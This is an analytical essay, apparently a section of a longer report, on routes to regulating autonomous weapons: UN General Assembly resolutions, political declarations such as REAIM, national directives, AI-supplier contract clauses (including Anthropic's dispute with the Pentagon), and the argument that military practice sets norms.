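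These numbers measure only civilian protection. A treaty without Russia, the United States or China does very little as arms control between rivals, because its members would be promising restraint mainly to states they did not expect to fight. The case for going outside the CCW is therefore strongest for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which a government might accept whatever its enemies did. It is weakest for detailed limits on area and time, which depend on reciprocity.

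### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, many of which are not parties to the CCW. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and created a new forum for discussing them, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The forum held two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

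The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its third resolution on autonomous weapons in three years on 6 November 2025, with 156 votes in favour. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes the resolution's warnings about an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions, voted against it, as did Russia. In 2026 support was at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

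A change of a few votes means little, partly because the 2024 figure comes from the full Assembly and the 2025 figure from its committee, where attendance differs. The American switch mattered far more than the change in the total. Large majorities also overstate support for a treaty, since a government can vote for more talks without wanting to be bound. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, well below 163, and only 76 had backed negotiations on the actual text.

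A resolution can also start treaty negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of a human-control rule could do the same if the CCW's work fails in 2028. They would at least have a text that governments had already spent years working on.

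The Assembly can help states finish a treaty, but it cannot make the states that own a weapon sign it. It also used its majority in 2017 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and no state that has nuclear weapons has joined.

### Political declarations

Declarations are quicker to agree on than treaties because governments risk less by signing them. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Its signatories say they will legally review military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including many American allies but not Russia or China.

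The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit has ended with a text that governments could endorse:

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

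REAIM lost about 40% of its supporting governments in three years, including the two strongest. A treaty with those losses would be in crisis, but the governments that stayed away from REAIM's 2026 text did not have to give notice or explain themselves. This weakness of declarations matters most when a government changes. The American declaration records what Washington said in 2023, and a later administration does not have to comply with it.

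Declarations have one advantage over the Geneva talks because they cover military AI as a whole. Strikes on targets that software proposed and an officer approved probably fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that the expert group adopted in September, but REAIM and the American declaration both clearly cover them. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the two sets of discussions. A declaration might cover more cases of automation bias than a protocol would, though with less force.

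### National policy

A national policy can change what soldiers do without any other country's agreement. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve many systems twice before they are fielded. This lets officials stop a particular weapon, a power that neither a UN resolution nor a declaration gives anyone.

The same officials can waive the rules. The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review in cases of urgent military need. An outsider who thinks the Pentagon has broken its own policy has nowhere to take the complaint. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days but would have to pass a law to block them.

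President Trump's June 2026 order to revise the directive shows how few obstacles there are to changing it. Xinhua reports that his memorandum allowed 90 days, so the deadline must have fallen between 30 August and 28 September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Xinhua also notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble those the American delegation helped remove from the UN text. Washington may be content to follow such rules as long as it can change them on its own, which is consistent with its arguments for voluntary norms. Or it may have helped remove them in Geneva because it was planning to loosen them at home. The revised directive will be good evidence of which explanation is right.

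Even if the directive stays strict, it gives other countries little assurance. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Britain's policy, for example, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An American and a British officer could each follow their own country's policy and still disagree about whether to launch the same drone.

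### Clauses in supplier contracts

A company that sells AI to an army can refuse to let the army use it in autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies governed what it did, and that a contractor should not have a say in military operations.

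On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts what defense contractors may buy. The government normally reserves that label for firms connected to foreign adversaries.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The published terms bar the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This ties the contract to the directive that the president has since ordered the Pentagon to revise. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the restriction. A dispute over a new directive would test that claim, but the public might never learn of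 the dispute if the work were classified.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law. As a result, the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither gave anybody a right to human control over weapons.

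The episode shows that a contractual restriction can have a practical effect quickly, since the Pentagon plainly thought this one was worth fighting. It also shows how easily a large customer can go to a competitor. Suppose four companies could do the work and each independently has an 80% chance of insisting on the same clause. The chance that all four insist is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which leaves the customer a 59% chance of finding at least one that will drop it.

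Anthropic's restriction had the same gap as the September report. The war with Iran began the day after the president's order, and the company's chatbot reportedly helped the military identify targets from the first day. By the Pentagon's account, people made the final decisions, so the chatbot was not acting as a fully autonomous weapon and the disputed clause would not have prevented this use.

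Contracts matter even less for small drones, because a supplier cannot switch off open-source software on a drone in flight the way it can suspend a model that runs on its own servers. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia used a computer that its maker does not sell in Russia.

### Whether practice is setting the norm first

All these routes assume that governments agree on a norm and then apply it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armies often create the norm first, by developing, testing and using weapons. When many armies do something for long enough, their staff come to regard it as normal and appropriate, although no government has defended it in public. By the time diplomats discuss human control, officers and engineers may already share an idea of how much is enough.

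Air defence is their main example. Armies have used guns and missiles with automatic modes for decades, and each faster generation has left crews less time and information to question the machine. Bode and Tom Watts examined these systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and concluded that they had already set a low standard for what counts as control. The Patriot crews who relied on the automatic settings in Iraq in 2003 were following their units' established practice. On this account, whenever diplomats exempt existing air defences, they also endorse the habits that came with them.

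Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, took a very different view, calling the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them to the preparatory meeting. Governments that had argued for a decade now had a common description of the weapons, a shared statement that control and human judgement are necessary, and a list of measures to secure them. He accepted that no delegation had got its preferred outcome and told the delegates that the work was not complete.

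What armies do does not necessarily show what the norm is, because people often break norms. How they talk about it afterwards also matters. In 1939, Germany falsified a submarine's log rather than admit that it had sunk a liner without warning, which in a way acknowledged the rule against doing so. A text that both Russia and the United States have accepted makes it a little more awkward for either to say openly that it has dispensed with human control.

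By that measure, the recent signs are poor. In 2021 the Turkish manufacturer STM denied that its Kargu drone attacks without an operator. In 2026, at an event hosted by his country's embassy, a Ukrainian drone maker described a fully autonomous attack, apparently with pride. Two remarks by businessmen are weak evidence that a norm is changing, and Ukraine gets more indulgence than most countries would because it is fighting an invasion. But the drone maker would probably have kept quiet if the taboo were strong.

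The September text does little to counter this. The Americans and Russians cut it until it contained little that their forces were not already prepared to do, and in some respects it is less demanding than the Pentagon's 2023 directive. An army could relax its practice considerably and still comply. Bode and Huelss therefore seem closer to the truth about where the standard is heading, even if the chair is right that a common text is better than none.

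The two processes could come together in the next two years. The United States has proposed that governments voluntarily describe to one another how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and its delegate said these exchanges would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". India wants something similar. The exchanges would give outsiders useful information they now lack, but they would also let the armies with the most autonomous weapons present their current practices as the starting point for the rule. Governments that want a stricter standard would do well to propose figures for area, time and number of engagements before the exchanges begin.
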